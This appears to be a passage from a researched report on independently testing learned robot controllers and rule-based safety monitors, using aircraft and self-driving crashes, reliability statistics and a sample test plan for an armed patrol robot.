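MCAS was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push two airliners into dives that their crews could not stop. The crashes killed 346 people.

Both accidents began with a bad sensor reading. On the first aircraft, operated by Lion Air, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The 737 MAX had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight and never compared it with the other. The rule MCAS followed was also wrong, because whenever the pilots brought the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again, with no limit on how often.

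Boeing relied on the pilots as the backup but had left MCAS out of their manuals. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew landed safely after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them find the switches that cut power to the motor moving the tail. The two flights are a rough natural experiment because the aircraft and the false reading were the same, and the main difference was whether someone disconnected the automatic system.

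Although MCAS did not monitor a learned controller, it could override whoever was in control, as designers want safety monitors for such controllers to do. It made the aircraft less safe because it overrode the pilots on weak evidence. Boeing later changed MCAS so that, like the F-16's system, it does not act on doubtful data. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It can also act only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

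Designers could easily make the same mistake with the patrol robot. If one faulty range sensor can make the robot swerve around an obstacle that isn't there, the rule-based layer could steer it into a person the learned layer had correctly detected. Braking is usually a safer response to doubtful data, although not when another vehicle is following.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, found that the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, so it was then more than 100 metres away from her and had ample room to stop.

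The car's software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing the car's path. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A separate braking layer is supposed to catch such failures of perception and prediction.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber turned it off whenever Uber's computer was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, but these simulations are the closest thing to a comparison with and without the layer in any of these accidents.

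Uber's software also had a bad rule. When it detected an emergency, it delayed hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Uber expected the safety driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and left Volvo's braking on.

The main lesson is that people can have an understandable reason to disable a layer, as Uber did. Engineers on a police robot project will be tempted to turn off the monitor when it keeps stopping the robot during a demonstration.

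### Which failures layered control removes, moves and adds

Layered control can prevent failures when the learned layer commands an action that would break a measurable limit, the sensors are accurate, and a safe action is still available. These failures include driving into a wall, leaving a geofence, and speeding up after a cyberattack. The X-62A and the Pisa rover are good evidence for this, and on the F-16, such a layer has worked for years in ordinary service.

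Layered control moves other failures to a different part of the robot. A mistake by the learned layer becomes harmless only if a sensor detects the danger and somebody has written the right rule for it. The Tornado was lost partly because a rule was too broad, and the 737 MAX crashes happened partly because a system relied on one sensor. RoboGuard's remaining failures came from its constraints, not its formal checking. Moving a failure still helps, because testers know where to look. They can feed the robot a false distance or unplug a sensor. They can also read a rule aloud to someone who works on the site, which they can't do with a neural network.

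The extra layer also creates failures that the robot would not otherwise have. It can override a correct decision, as MCAS did, or put a safe vehicle in danger by stopping it. The two layers can also interfere with each other, which was Uber's reason for switching one off. Each of these failures becomes more likely as the rule-based layer gains more power over the robot.

For an armed robot, this suggests letting the rule-based layer forbid any shot but never order one. A false reading could then stop the robot from firing when soldiers needed it to, which may lead to deaths in combat, but it could not by itself cause a shooting like that of the Tornado.

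## How many tests would show that a robot is safe enough?

The F-16's ground-collision system made 1,670 pull-ups in flight tests without a failure. A system that failed on average once in every 1,000 pull-ups would have about a 19% chance of matching that record. Testers can calculate which failure rates a clean record rules out, and the rates that remain possible are usually higher than the record suggests.

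### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the patrol robot has the same probability p of failing to stop for a person in every trial, and no trial affects the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually reject any value of p that would have made the clean record less than 5% likely. The upper bound is the value for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

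The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The bound is about 1 in 560 for the F-16's 1,670 pull-ups and 8% for the 35 attacks that RoboGuard stopped on a real robot. By this standard, a robot that completes NIST's 10 repetitions without a fault could still fail 26% of the time.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence. It means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the robot is better than the bound, because that chance also depends on how likely the robot was to be that good before testing.

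The table shows how many trials without a failure each safety target requires, and how long those trials would take if testers ran one every two minutes, day and night.

| Failure rate is below | Clean trials needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 11 years |

A test that allows no failures can reject a good robot. If the target is 1 failure in 1,000 trials, a robot that fails only once in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. Testers can allow one failure if they plan about 4,740 trials, but they have to decide this beforehand. If they plan 2,995 and extend the test only after seeing a failure, a robot whose failure rate is exactly at the target will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

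### Why the lowest rates are out of reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a computer that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. If testers ran one such computer continuously, they would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

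Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones are rarer. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from six programs and found that the last fault that engineers had to remove would take 45,000 to 680,000 years to appear. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in a command and control system, where almost 12 times as much testing raised the average time between failures less than fourfold.

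Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a system will keep working when all we know is that it has not failed so far. If it has run for a time t₀ without failure, its chance of running for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A robot that has patrolled for 1,000 hours without an accident therefore has only an even chance of completing the next 1,000 without one.

The best-known calculation for self-driving cars is in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving car would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. In the journal version,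 Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, and that a test of that length would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement if it existed.

The self-driving taxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to RAND's first distance. By its count, its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, while human drivers in the same places would have had about 58. This is strong evidence, and outsiders can check it against the crash reports that Waymo must file with the road-safety regulator. But Waymo collected these miles by putting its cars into service, so a regulator could not have used them to decide beforehand whether to allow the cars. The count also combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't answer RAND's question about deaths alone.

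Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to test for injuries, because injuries are much more common than deaths. Testers of the patrol robot can likewise measure bumps and near misses, but they then have to assume that a robot with fewer near misses will also kill fewer people. That assumption may be wrong if the robot's rare failures are unusually severe.

### Testing two layers separately

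Layered control seems to offer a way round these numbers. If the learned layer makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 trials, and the monitor misses one error in 1,000, the robot causes harm once in a million trials:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Testers can support each of the two rates with 2,995 clean trials, or about 6,000 in total instead of 3 million. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%, and the joint confidence is at least 90%. Raising it to 95% takes 3,688 clean trials of each layer.

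The multiplication is valid only if the second number is the share of the learned layer's real errors that the monitor misses. Testers can measure that share only from trials in which the learned layer errs. If it errs once in 1,000 trials, they need about 3 million trials to collect 3,000 real errors, so the multiplication no longer reduces the number of trials needed.

Testers can still shorten the testing by fault injection, which means causing errors deliberately. They might delete the person from the network's output or replace its command with full speed ahead, much as Nesti and colleagues did with their rover. They can then test the monitor on 3,000 errors in four days. However, deleting a person from the network's output leaves the camera and the laser working normally. Real errors often happen because the scene is difficult, and a scene that makes the learned layer fail may make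 the monitor fail too.

Recordings are a useful check on the artificial errors. Testers can run a new network on thousands of hours of stored sensor data, pick out its real mistakes and feed the same data to the monitor. This is much faster than waiting for mistakes to occur on a test site, although someone still has to label what was really there.

Analysts also have to count the monitor's mistakes correctly, which is difficult for reasons Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If the monitor lets a command through, the recording usually shows whether danger followed. If the monitor brakes, the recording can't show what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct the scene without the braking, and the result depends on their model.

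Salako and Muhammad give an invented example of 50,000 decisions with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only "four failures", assessors couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Salako and Muhammad show that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously. Assessors also need to know how many decisions involved real danger. If only 200 did, the monitor missed 1% of the dangers, even though it missed a danger in only 1 of every 25,000 decisions overall.

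### Faults that both layers share

Suppose the monitor relies on the same camera as the learned layer, and 5% of the learned layer's errors happen because low sun has blinded that camera. The monitor misses those errors, so the robot causes harm in 1 trial out of 20,000 (5% of 1 in 1,000), 50 times the rate estimated from the tests. Nearly all the remaining harm comes from the shared camera, so better monitoring software would barely reduce this rate, and adding a second type of sensor would help much more.

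Testing can easily miss a fault that several programs share. Butler and Finelli imagine separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being harder than others, so that when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, found clear evidence that using different versions improves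 reliability, but no agreement on how much.

A very simple monitor may avoid part of this problem. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design whose second layer must be so simple that it may have no faults at all. A faultless monitor catches every error, however hard the input, so engineers can calculate the risk by multiplying the learned layer's error rate by the chance that the monitor has a fault. If the learned layer fails 1 time in 1,000 and engineers are 99% sure that the braking rule is faultless, the result is 1 in 100,000. For the patrol robot, though, that 99% has to cover the sensors as well as the rule.

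### What breaks the calculation

These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the robot's real work. Ten checks in one second on the same pedestrian are closer to one trial than to ten. The same is true of 3,000 runs past one mannequin on a sunny afternoon.

The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, people and threats. Testers don't have to try them all, just as a pollster doesn't have to reach every voter, because the 3/n rule doesn't depend on how many combinations exist. But they must test each condition in roughly the proportion the robot will meet it in service. Suppose a robot never fails by day and fails once in 100 encounters at night. If only 30 of 2,995 trials take place at night, there is a 74% chance that none of them fails. If half the robot's encounters in service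 are at night, it will then fail on average once in 200 encounters.

Testers could run 2,995 trials in each important condition. Covering day and night on both dry and wet ground would take about 12,000 trials. This works for a fenced site where somebody can count how often it rains, but less well for a war, because nobody knows in advance where the robot will fight or what it will meet there.

A robot's failure rate across ordinary encounters is almost meaningless when an enemy can choose the situations it faces. The robot might fail in one situation out of a million, but if an intruder finds that situation and can recreate it, the robot will fail nearly every time. Testers therefore need to measure how many attackers can make the robot fail, instead of how many encounters it fails in. If ten skilled teams each spend a week trying to fool the robot and none succeeds, testers can say with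 95% confidence only that no more than 26% of similar teams would succeed. That limit applies only to teams with similar skill, time and knowledge of the robot.

Each software update restarts the count of trials. A network that engineers can retrain in a day, like RACER's, could be out of date before a four-day test of 2,995 trials ends. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. In a layered design, earlier tests of the monitor also lose some of their value when the network is retrained, because the network may make different errors.

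### Getting by with fewer trials

Testers can use simulation to concentrate on rare dangers. Suppose a child steps out close to the robot in one encounter out of 10,000. Testers can simulate this in every run. If the robot hits the child in 2% of runs, these encounters add 2 collisions per million encounters to its overall rate. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Testers can also let a program adjust the child's speed, the light and the angle until the robot fails. This search helps find faults, but it doesn't measure the real failure rate, because the program selects conditions that are likely to make the robot fail. Both methods miss anything that the simulator leaves out, such as a laser beam passing through a glass door.

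Evidence from before the test can also reduce the number of trials. Zhao and colleagues start from a limited claim, for example that engineers are 80% confident that the failure rate is no higher than a goal g. Their method then makes the most cautious assumption that fits the claim. For a clean record, the confidence that the rate is below a limit p is at least:

c(1 − g)^n / [c(1 − g)^n + (1 − c)(1 − p)^n]

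Here c is the engineers' confidence before the test. With a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, 80% confidence at the start becomes 95% after about 1,730 clean trials. Reaching 95% takes 830 trials if the engineers start at 90%, and 3,270 if they start at 50%. The last figure is more than the ordinary method needs, so starting confidence that low does not reduce testing. The method also does not make the most ambitious targets practical to test. If the goal and the limit are both 1,000 times lower, engineers who start at 90% still need about 830,000 trials.

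Zhao and colleagues suggest that the starting confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the vehicle, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A company's history is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after ten projects have all succeeded, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11/12, or about 92%, if the projects are alike. Makers will be tempted to set the starting confidence too high, so an independent assessor should choose it.

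Staged release collects evidence in real use while limiting the harm. The Department of Defense suggests certifying an autonomous system for a few tasks first and adding others as it performs well, much as people earn qualifications during training. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a stage has a 90% chance of finishing without a failure only if it is no more than one-ninth as long as the failure-free record before it. After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the army could plan about 330 more. Evidence about the design would justify longer stages. Each stage still uses bystanders as test subjects, so a supervisor with an emergency stop should watch the early ones.

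### Safe enough compared with what?

Statistics can't determine which failure rate is acceptable. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) says that legislation, the courts or both might set the standard for cars. Waymo decides for itself before each release, using a written argument, called a safety case, that the car is safe enough for its intended use. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no numerical standard. An army or a maker that sets its own pass mark can choose one that it already knows the robot will meet. The legislature or city council that answers to the people at risk should therefore set the pass mark, before anyone sees the test results.

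One possible standard is human performance. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones, to measure the cars' effect on current safety. In other research, it uses a stricter standard, a sober driver who is watching the danger. The choice also matters for police robots, since a robot could be safer than the average guard but more dangerous than a careful one. If the site had no guard before, the robot's entire collision risk is new.

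RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* argues against requiring self-driving cars to perform much better than human drivers before they are introduced. It compares 500 scenarios and finds that introducing the cars sooner, and letting them improve faster, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. The argument is strong for cars because human drivers kill so many people. It could also apply to a robot that clears mines, but hardly to one that patrols a car park where almost nobody gets hurt.

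Another approach is to set a tolerable rate of harm. Civil aircraft have a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Littlewood and Strigini translate into about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Similarly, if patrol robots had one harmful failure per million encounters, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each met 200 people a day would harm about 73 people a year. That might be tolerable for bruised shins, but not for bullet wounds. Each kind of harm therefore needs its own limit, and the limit should fall as the fleet grows.

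The strictest option allows no added risk to bystanders. Suppose a robot prevents three injuries to guards each year and causes one to a bystander. It reduces total injuries but moves some of the danger to people who never agreed to it. No finite number of tests can show that the added risk is exactly zero. A workable version would require that bystanders be no more likely to get hurt than before, and would count their injuries separately from those of guards and soldiers.

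### Why police and military thresholds may differ

Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Protection from an enemy tends to require advanced technology, while protection from the system's own faults requires a simple, conservative design. An army may reasonably accept a robot that breaks down more often if it keeps soldiers out of enemy fire. This justifies more risk to the soldiers it protects, but not necessarily to civilians who live nearby.

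Police robots work among people the police are supposed to protect, and officers can often wait, back away or send a person instead. The police threshold should therefore be strict about missed pedestrians and lenient about needless stops. An army in combat has to limit both kinds of error, and reducing one may increase the other.

The threshold should depend more on where the robot works and whom it meets than on who owns it. A military robot guarding a base at home in peacetime, where electricians and delivery drivers walk past, should meet the same limit for harm to bystanders as a police robot. If the army later sends it to a battlefield and accepts a different limit there, the tests from the base will not show that it meets the new limit.

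## What would an independent test campaign do, step by step?

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook sets out 29 methods for testing autonomous systems, with the costs and limitations of each. It offers advice that government test teams don't have to follow, since its scope statement reads "this guidebook is not a directive". It also excludes commercial systems not intended for military use, so it doesn't cover the police version of the patrol robot, but a university or private laboratory could still run the same tests.

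The Department wants testers to begin with single components, such as the camera and its network, and work up to the whole robot. They use each round of results to choose the next tests, because a test that the robot is sure to pass or fail reveals very little. For the patrol robot, testing starts on paper, moves to a computer and only then goes outdoors.

### Before the robot moves

Testers first need a written list of the robot's operating conditions and of the outcomes that count as failures. This list is hard to write. In the Department's example, engineers tell a robot arm not to touch objects and also to pick up a tool, which it can't do without touching the tool. If they instead give the arm a list of objects to avoid, it may hit anything not on the list. For the patrol robot, "never touch a person" would count a friendly pat from a guard as a failure. A more useful rule is that the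 robot must not hit anyone who comes into view at least 3.5 metres ahead, since it needs 3.4 metres to stop for a person walking towards it. A separate rule would specify where it must slow down because people may appear closer than that.

With such a list, everyone knows what counts as a failure before there are any results. But if the maker limits the conditions to dry days and standing adults, the robot may pass every test and still be dangerous on the real site. Having the test team help write the requirements, as the Department wants, should expose such gaps. People who helped specify a robot may later judge it too leniently, though, so someone else should sign the final report.

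The next step is to work out how the robot could cause harm. The team can use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which covers dangerous commands as well as broken parts. They list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of what controls what, ask how each command could lead to a loss, and then work out why the robot or its operator might give that command. A command can be dangerous if it is missing, given when it shouldn't be, given at the wrong time, or kept up for too long or too short a time. The patrol robot might fail to brake for a person, brake hard in front of a lorry that is following it, brake too late, or release its brakes too soon because someone has fallen in front of it and is now below the laser scanner's beam. In the case of the fall, every part would be working normally, much as in the San Francisco crash, where the Cruise car pulled over with a woman underneath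 it. The testers therefore need a dummy that can fall over.

The Department describes a case in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after the project had already been through its compulsory airworthiness and safety processes. The team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. One finding was that the manoeuvre for handing control safely from the software to a human might itself be unsafe. This is good evidence that the ordinary reviews missed things, but nobody knows how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident or how many dangers the team also missed. STPA doesn't produce probabilities, and its quality depends on who takes part, so a long list of hazards can look thorough even if nobody who works on the site helped to write it.

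Testers can then verify the rule-based layer formally, by proving mathematically that it obeys its specification. In one method, model checking, a program checks every state of a simplified model of the system. Suppose five events affect the weapon interlock: the guard approves a shot, the guard cancels it, the robot loses track of the person, the radio link drops, and the computer restarts. These events can happen in 120 orders, and a human tester would probably try only a handful. A model checker tries them all, and might find that a restart after a cancellation brings the old approval back. Other tools inspect the code without running it, and can find faults such as two processes that each wait for the other forever.

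But if the specification lets an approval last ten seconds without tying it to one person, the proof will confirm that the interlock follows a dangerous rule. The Department also warns that formal methods become expensive for large systems and may not suit complicated interactions with the physical world, but they work for the interlock and the braking rule because both are small.

According to the Department, testers can accept weaker evidence about the learned layer once they have validated a rule-based layer that will step in when needed. This is reasonable for the risk of driving into the fence, which the rule-based layer can measure, but not for the risk of mistaking an electrician for an intruder, which it cannot detect, or for any fault that blinds both layers.

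### Looking for the learned layer's limits

To test the learned layer, testers need images the maker has not seen. Makers normally divide their data into one set to train the network, one to tune it, and one to test it. But a maker who checks every new version against the same test set will gradually fit the network to that set. Outside testers should therefore collect their own images, preferably on the site the robot will patrol, and keep them secret.

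This step shows how often the network misses people, how often it reports people who aren't there, and how long it takes. Overall accuracy can be badly misleading. If one image in 100 contains a person, a network that never reports anybody is 99% accurate. The share of people it finds is a better measure, but it can also hide a weakness. A network that finds 990 out of 1,000 people could still miss ten of the 20 who were crouching.

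A network can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. The Department imagines a vehicle that recognises stop signs by their shade of red, and so brakes for anything else of that colour. Testers can look for such shortcuts by changing one feature at a time, for example by dressing the same person in different clothes.

Simulation lets testers try far more situations than they could stage. A search program can concentrate on situations where a small change turns a safe stop into a collision. The patrol robot needs 1.6 metres to stop at full speed. If the search finds collisions with people who step out 2.5 metres ahead at dusk and stand still, the robot must be reacting too late. The extra 0.9 metres corresponds to a delay of 0.45 seconds at full speed. The testers can then look for the cause, and they know which distance and light to try outdoors.

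Running the simulation faster than real time can hide problems, because the robot's software may behave differently when its clock runs fast. The Department therefore recommends running the software at normal speed on the robot's own type of computer, to check that it makes decisions in time.

### Breaking things on purpose

Testers use fault injection to see what the robot does when something goes wrong. They can change sensor readings, delay messages, fill the computer's memory or crash one of its programs. One good test is to freeze the laser scanner on its last reading. If that reading showed an empty path, the robot will keep driving as if the path were still empty, travelling 2 metres for every second the fault goes undetected. Testers measure how long the monitor takes to detect the fault, whether the robot stops safely, and whether it recovers properly.

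Testers usually inject the faults they can think of one at a time, but serious accidents often involve several faults, as when the Patriot shot down the Tornado. With 20 possible faults, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so testing every combination outdoors soon becomes impractical. Testers can instead run the pairs in simulation and use the hazard analysis to choose which ones to repeat on the real robot.

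The robot then needs field trials with ordinary guards on real shifts, including the end of a night shift. If the guard approves each shot, testers check whether the screen shows enough information for a good decision. If the guard only supervises, they check whether an alarm brings a correct response in time. The Department wants more than questionnaires about whether operators liked the system, so testers might insert known mistakes into the robot's suggestions and count how many the guards catch. The result will probably be too favourable, because guards pay more attention when they know they are in a trial, and a two-week trial can't reproduce the boredom of six months without an alarm.

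Next, a separate team tries to make the robot fail. It might jam the radio, send false satellite signals, wear clothing that confuses the camera or throw a blanket over the scanner. The useful result is a list of attacks that worked, with the skill, time and money each one took. An attack that needs only a blanket matters more to a police force than one that needs a laboratory. If no attack works, the robot may still be vulnerable to attacks the team didn't think of. The Department points out that adversaries hide their plans and tactics, so a test team may prepare for the wrong enemy.

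### Certificates and new versions

With task-based certification, testers approve one job at a time. The patrol robot's first certificate might cover patrolling the fenced site in daylight, at up to 2 metres per second, with a supervisor present. Night patrols would need a second certificate. The evidence is a record of how well the robot did the whole job, which shows its usefulness better than a list of requirements it met. Judging a complicated job can be subjective, so testers need to define success beforehand.

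The larger problem is that people use equipment for jobs its designers never planned. The Department gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for stationary targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. Guards might likewise send a certified patrol robot into a crowd outside the gate. A certificate alone won't prevent this, but the rule-based layer can block a task the certificate doesn't cover, or make the robot leave an area the certificate doesn't cover.

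After each change to the robot, testers then have to decide how much to test again. Directive 3000.09 requires extra tests for each new operating state, such as a new mode for following intruders. If engineers change how the robot switches between states, the whole system may need another operational test. The Department recommends keeping safety-critical code separate from other code, so that changing a menu does not require new braking tests. Testers can also rerun old tests automatically in simulation after every update.

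Rerunning old tests shows whether old faults have returned, but it is poor at finding new ones. The separation between critical and other code may also be weaker than it looks. For example, an updated menu could send so many messages that braking commands arrive late. A short set of braking and interlock tests on the real robot is therefore worthwhile after every update, even one that seems harmless. Many of the worst failures are also too rare to appear before the robot enters service, so it is worth continuing to test it after that.

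### A plan for the patrol robot

The plan below covers four dangers. For the firing tests, the team replaces the gun with a lamp that lights up whenever the firing circuit closes.

| Danger | Main tests | Results that stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the fence line | Command full speed towards the line on dry and wet ground; shift the position estimate by known amounts; jam the satellite signal | The robot crosses the line in permitted conditions, or keeps driving when it no longer knows where it is |
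| Hitting a person | Use adult and child dummies that walk, crouch, fall and step backwards into its path; blind the camera; freeze the scanner | It hits dummies that it had room to avoid more often than the agreed limit, or one sensor fault makes both layers miss a dummy |
| Losing the radio link | Cut the link in open ground, in the gateway and just after an approval | It keeps driving without a link, its weapon stays unlocked, or it stops where it blocks an exit |
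| Firing without approval | Replay an old approval; swap the approved person for another; restart the computer; have the learned layer command a shot | The lamp lights once without a valid approval |

The testers must turn each entry into a set of precise test cases. Chur and colleagues give a test case four parts: the state beforehand, the input, the expected outcome, and the state afterwards. In one test of the radio link, the armed robot is patrolling towards the gate, and a guard has just approved a shot that it hasn't yet taken. The input is a jammer that cuts the link. Since the guard's console sends a signal every second and the interlock tolerates only one missing signal, the weapon should lock within about two seconds, even if the approval has not expired. The robot should also stop. Afterwards, the testers check where it stopped and whether its log recorded the moment the link failed.

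Where the robot stops matters because waiting for instructions can also be dangerous. In the Physics Today article *Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer*, Cummings describes a power cut in San Francisco during which Waymo's cars stopped to wait for their remote operators and gridlocked the city. A patrol robot that stops in the only gateway could hold up an ambulance. If its scanner still works, it might need to roll clear before stopping.

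A single unapproved firing signal should stop deployment of the armed version. The interlock is supposed to allow no exceptions, so one failure means the design, wiring or software is wrong. The unarmed version could still go ahead if it passed the other tests. For collisions, testers should set a maximum failure rate instead, because sensors and ground conditions vary. That limit determines how many trials they have to run. They should also stop deployment after any serious failure that nobody can explain, even if the overall rate is acceptable, because the unknown cause might be much more common at another site.

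Some bad results only restrict the conditions in which the robot may work. If it misses people only in fog, guards could use it on clear days, provided that something reliable stops it when fog arrives. Relying on a guard to watch the weather would not be enough, because the guard may not notice the fog late at night.

### Simulation or the field?

Cummings argues that testers of AI weapons who rely only on simulation could make catastrophic oversights, and that only real-world testing uncovers some kinds of failure. The Department is more enthusiastic about simulation, which is cheap, fast and safe, but it also says that simulation should supplement live testing, not replace it. Both agree that testers need the two methods, but they disagree about which is more neglected.

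Research papers support Cummings on this point. Of the 59 papers on test environments that Chur and colleagues reviewed, 43 dealt mainly with simulation and 13 with real-world testing. The review counted papers rather than tests run by companies or armies, and simulation may be easier to publish. Chur and colleagues also note that simulators struggle with friction, bending materials and noisy sensors. These determine whether the patrol robot stops on wet leaves or detects a person in the rain.

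Field trials can show how far to trust a simulator. The Department recommends running the same tests in the simulator and in the field, and treating a disagreement as a sign that the simulator is probably wrong. Engineers then correct it and repeat the simulated tests. They need to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose the simulator predicts that the robot always stops in 1.6 metres, while the real robot averages 1.6 metres but sometimes takes 2.1. The averages match, but the simulation leaves out the longer stops, which are the ones that could injure someone. Engineers also need to check the adjusted simulator against new field runs, because matching the trials they used to adjust it doesn't show that it can predict other results.

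Testers can also combine the two in what the Department calls live, virtual and constructive testing. A real robot can drive around a real site while a computer sends it simulated intruders, which lets testers try armed encounters without putting anyone in front of a weapon. But if the computer inserts the intruder directly into the robot's software, the test leaves out the effects of the camera lens, rain and glare, so testers learn little about the robot's perception.

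The physical test ranges that Cummings wants would meet a need. According to the Department, existing ranges have outdated equipment and lack the software and computing power to evaluate autonomous systems. The few facilities that can evaluate them mostly developed around individual projects.

Still, a range would solve only part of the problem Cummings identifies. The self-driving crashes she studied happened on public streets, among people acting without instructions. Actors following a script on a range might never have produced them. A range is good for testing brakes, sensors, radios and planned attacks. To find out how the public behaves around a robot, testers also need to introduce it into real use slowly and under supervision.

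Congress has considered expanding the places where such tests can happen. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in a subcommittee text from May 2026, would require the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center to list every American test facility that the military could use, including sites belonging to universities, states and companies. The list would be due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The bill would also allow the Center's director to set up regional test hubs in the United States and abroad. When choosing locations, the director would have to consider whether each region suited realistic threats and environmental conditions.

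The hubs might help makers more than independent testers. The House Armed Services Committee text defines the outside "qualified partners" who could use the list as organisations that are developing capabilities for the Department. A contractor or a university working on a weapon could qualify, but a laboratory that only checks other people's robots might not. The section does not mention police forces and provides no money of its own. However, a bipartisan group of representatives launched a caucus in October 2026 to promote ranges (Stassis, 2026, *Congressmen launch bipartisan military range, test facility caucus*).

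### What testers need from the maker

A team with access only to the finished robot could run the dummy tests and little else. To find out why the robot failed, the team needs logs of what the sensors recorded, what the learned layer proposed, what the rule-based layer changed, and what the motors did. The Department calls the recording of a system's internal decisions "cognitive instrumentation". With it, testers can tell whether the robot hit a dummy because of a dirty lens, a gap in the training data or a mistake in the code, each of which needs a different repair.

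Testers also need interfaces through which they can feed the robot false readings, delay its messages and replace its commands. Without them, testers can inject faults only by physical means, such as covering lenses and pulling out cables. Engineers have to build these interfaces in from the start and lock them before the robot enters service so that an attacker can't use them.

The team must know exactly which version it is testing. It needs an identifying code for the network's weights and for the rest of the software, so the maker cannot change the robot afterwards and keep the certificate. It also needs enough access to the training data to check that its test images are new.

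Makers may refuse much of this. The Department warns that companies may call key data proprietary, or use their own labels and formats, which outsiders can't easily read. It's best to settle access before the purchase, when the buyer can still choose another maker. The Pentagon can write access into its contracts, but a police department that wants three robots has much less bargaining power. Police departments would do better to buy together or rely on a state rule that applies to every seller.

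Access to the machine is of limited use if the testers can't act on what they find. The guidebook leaves out organisational roles, so it gives them no power to publish their results or block a release. A buyer could grant both powers. No version would enter service without a certificate from the testers, unless a senior official overruled them in writing, with reasons, and sent a copy to the legislature or city council. An army could still field a flawed robot in an emergency, but a named person would have to take responsibility. The testers should also be free to publish an edited report. The maker could have a few weeks to point out errors and repair security holes, but couldn't veto publication.

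## Which standards could such a robot be judged against?

If an independent laboratory reports that the patrol robot hit 3 dummies in 10,000 trials, somebody still has to decide whether 3 is too many. A standard can settle this by setting a pass mark in advance, but most safety standards instead specify how engineers should rank a danger, how much work they should put into controlling it, and who must sign for the remaining risk.

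The way engineers rank dangers can change how a robot is judged. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) criticises a common method that multiplies three scores, for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. A mild failure that is rare but hard to detect scores 1 × 1 × 10 = 10, so the method gives both equal priority, though only the first could kill someone.

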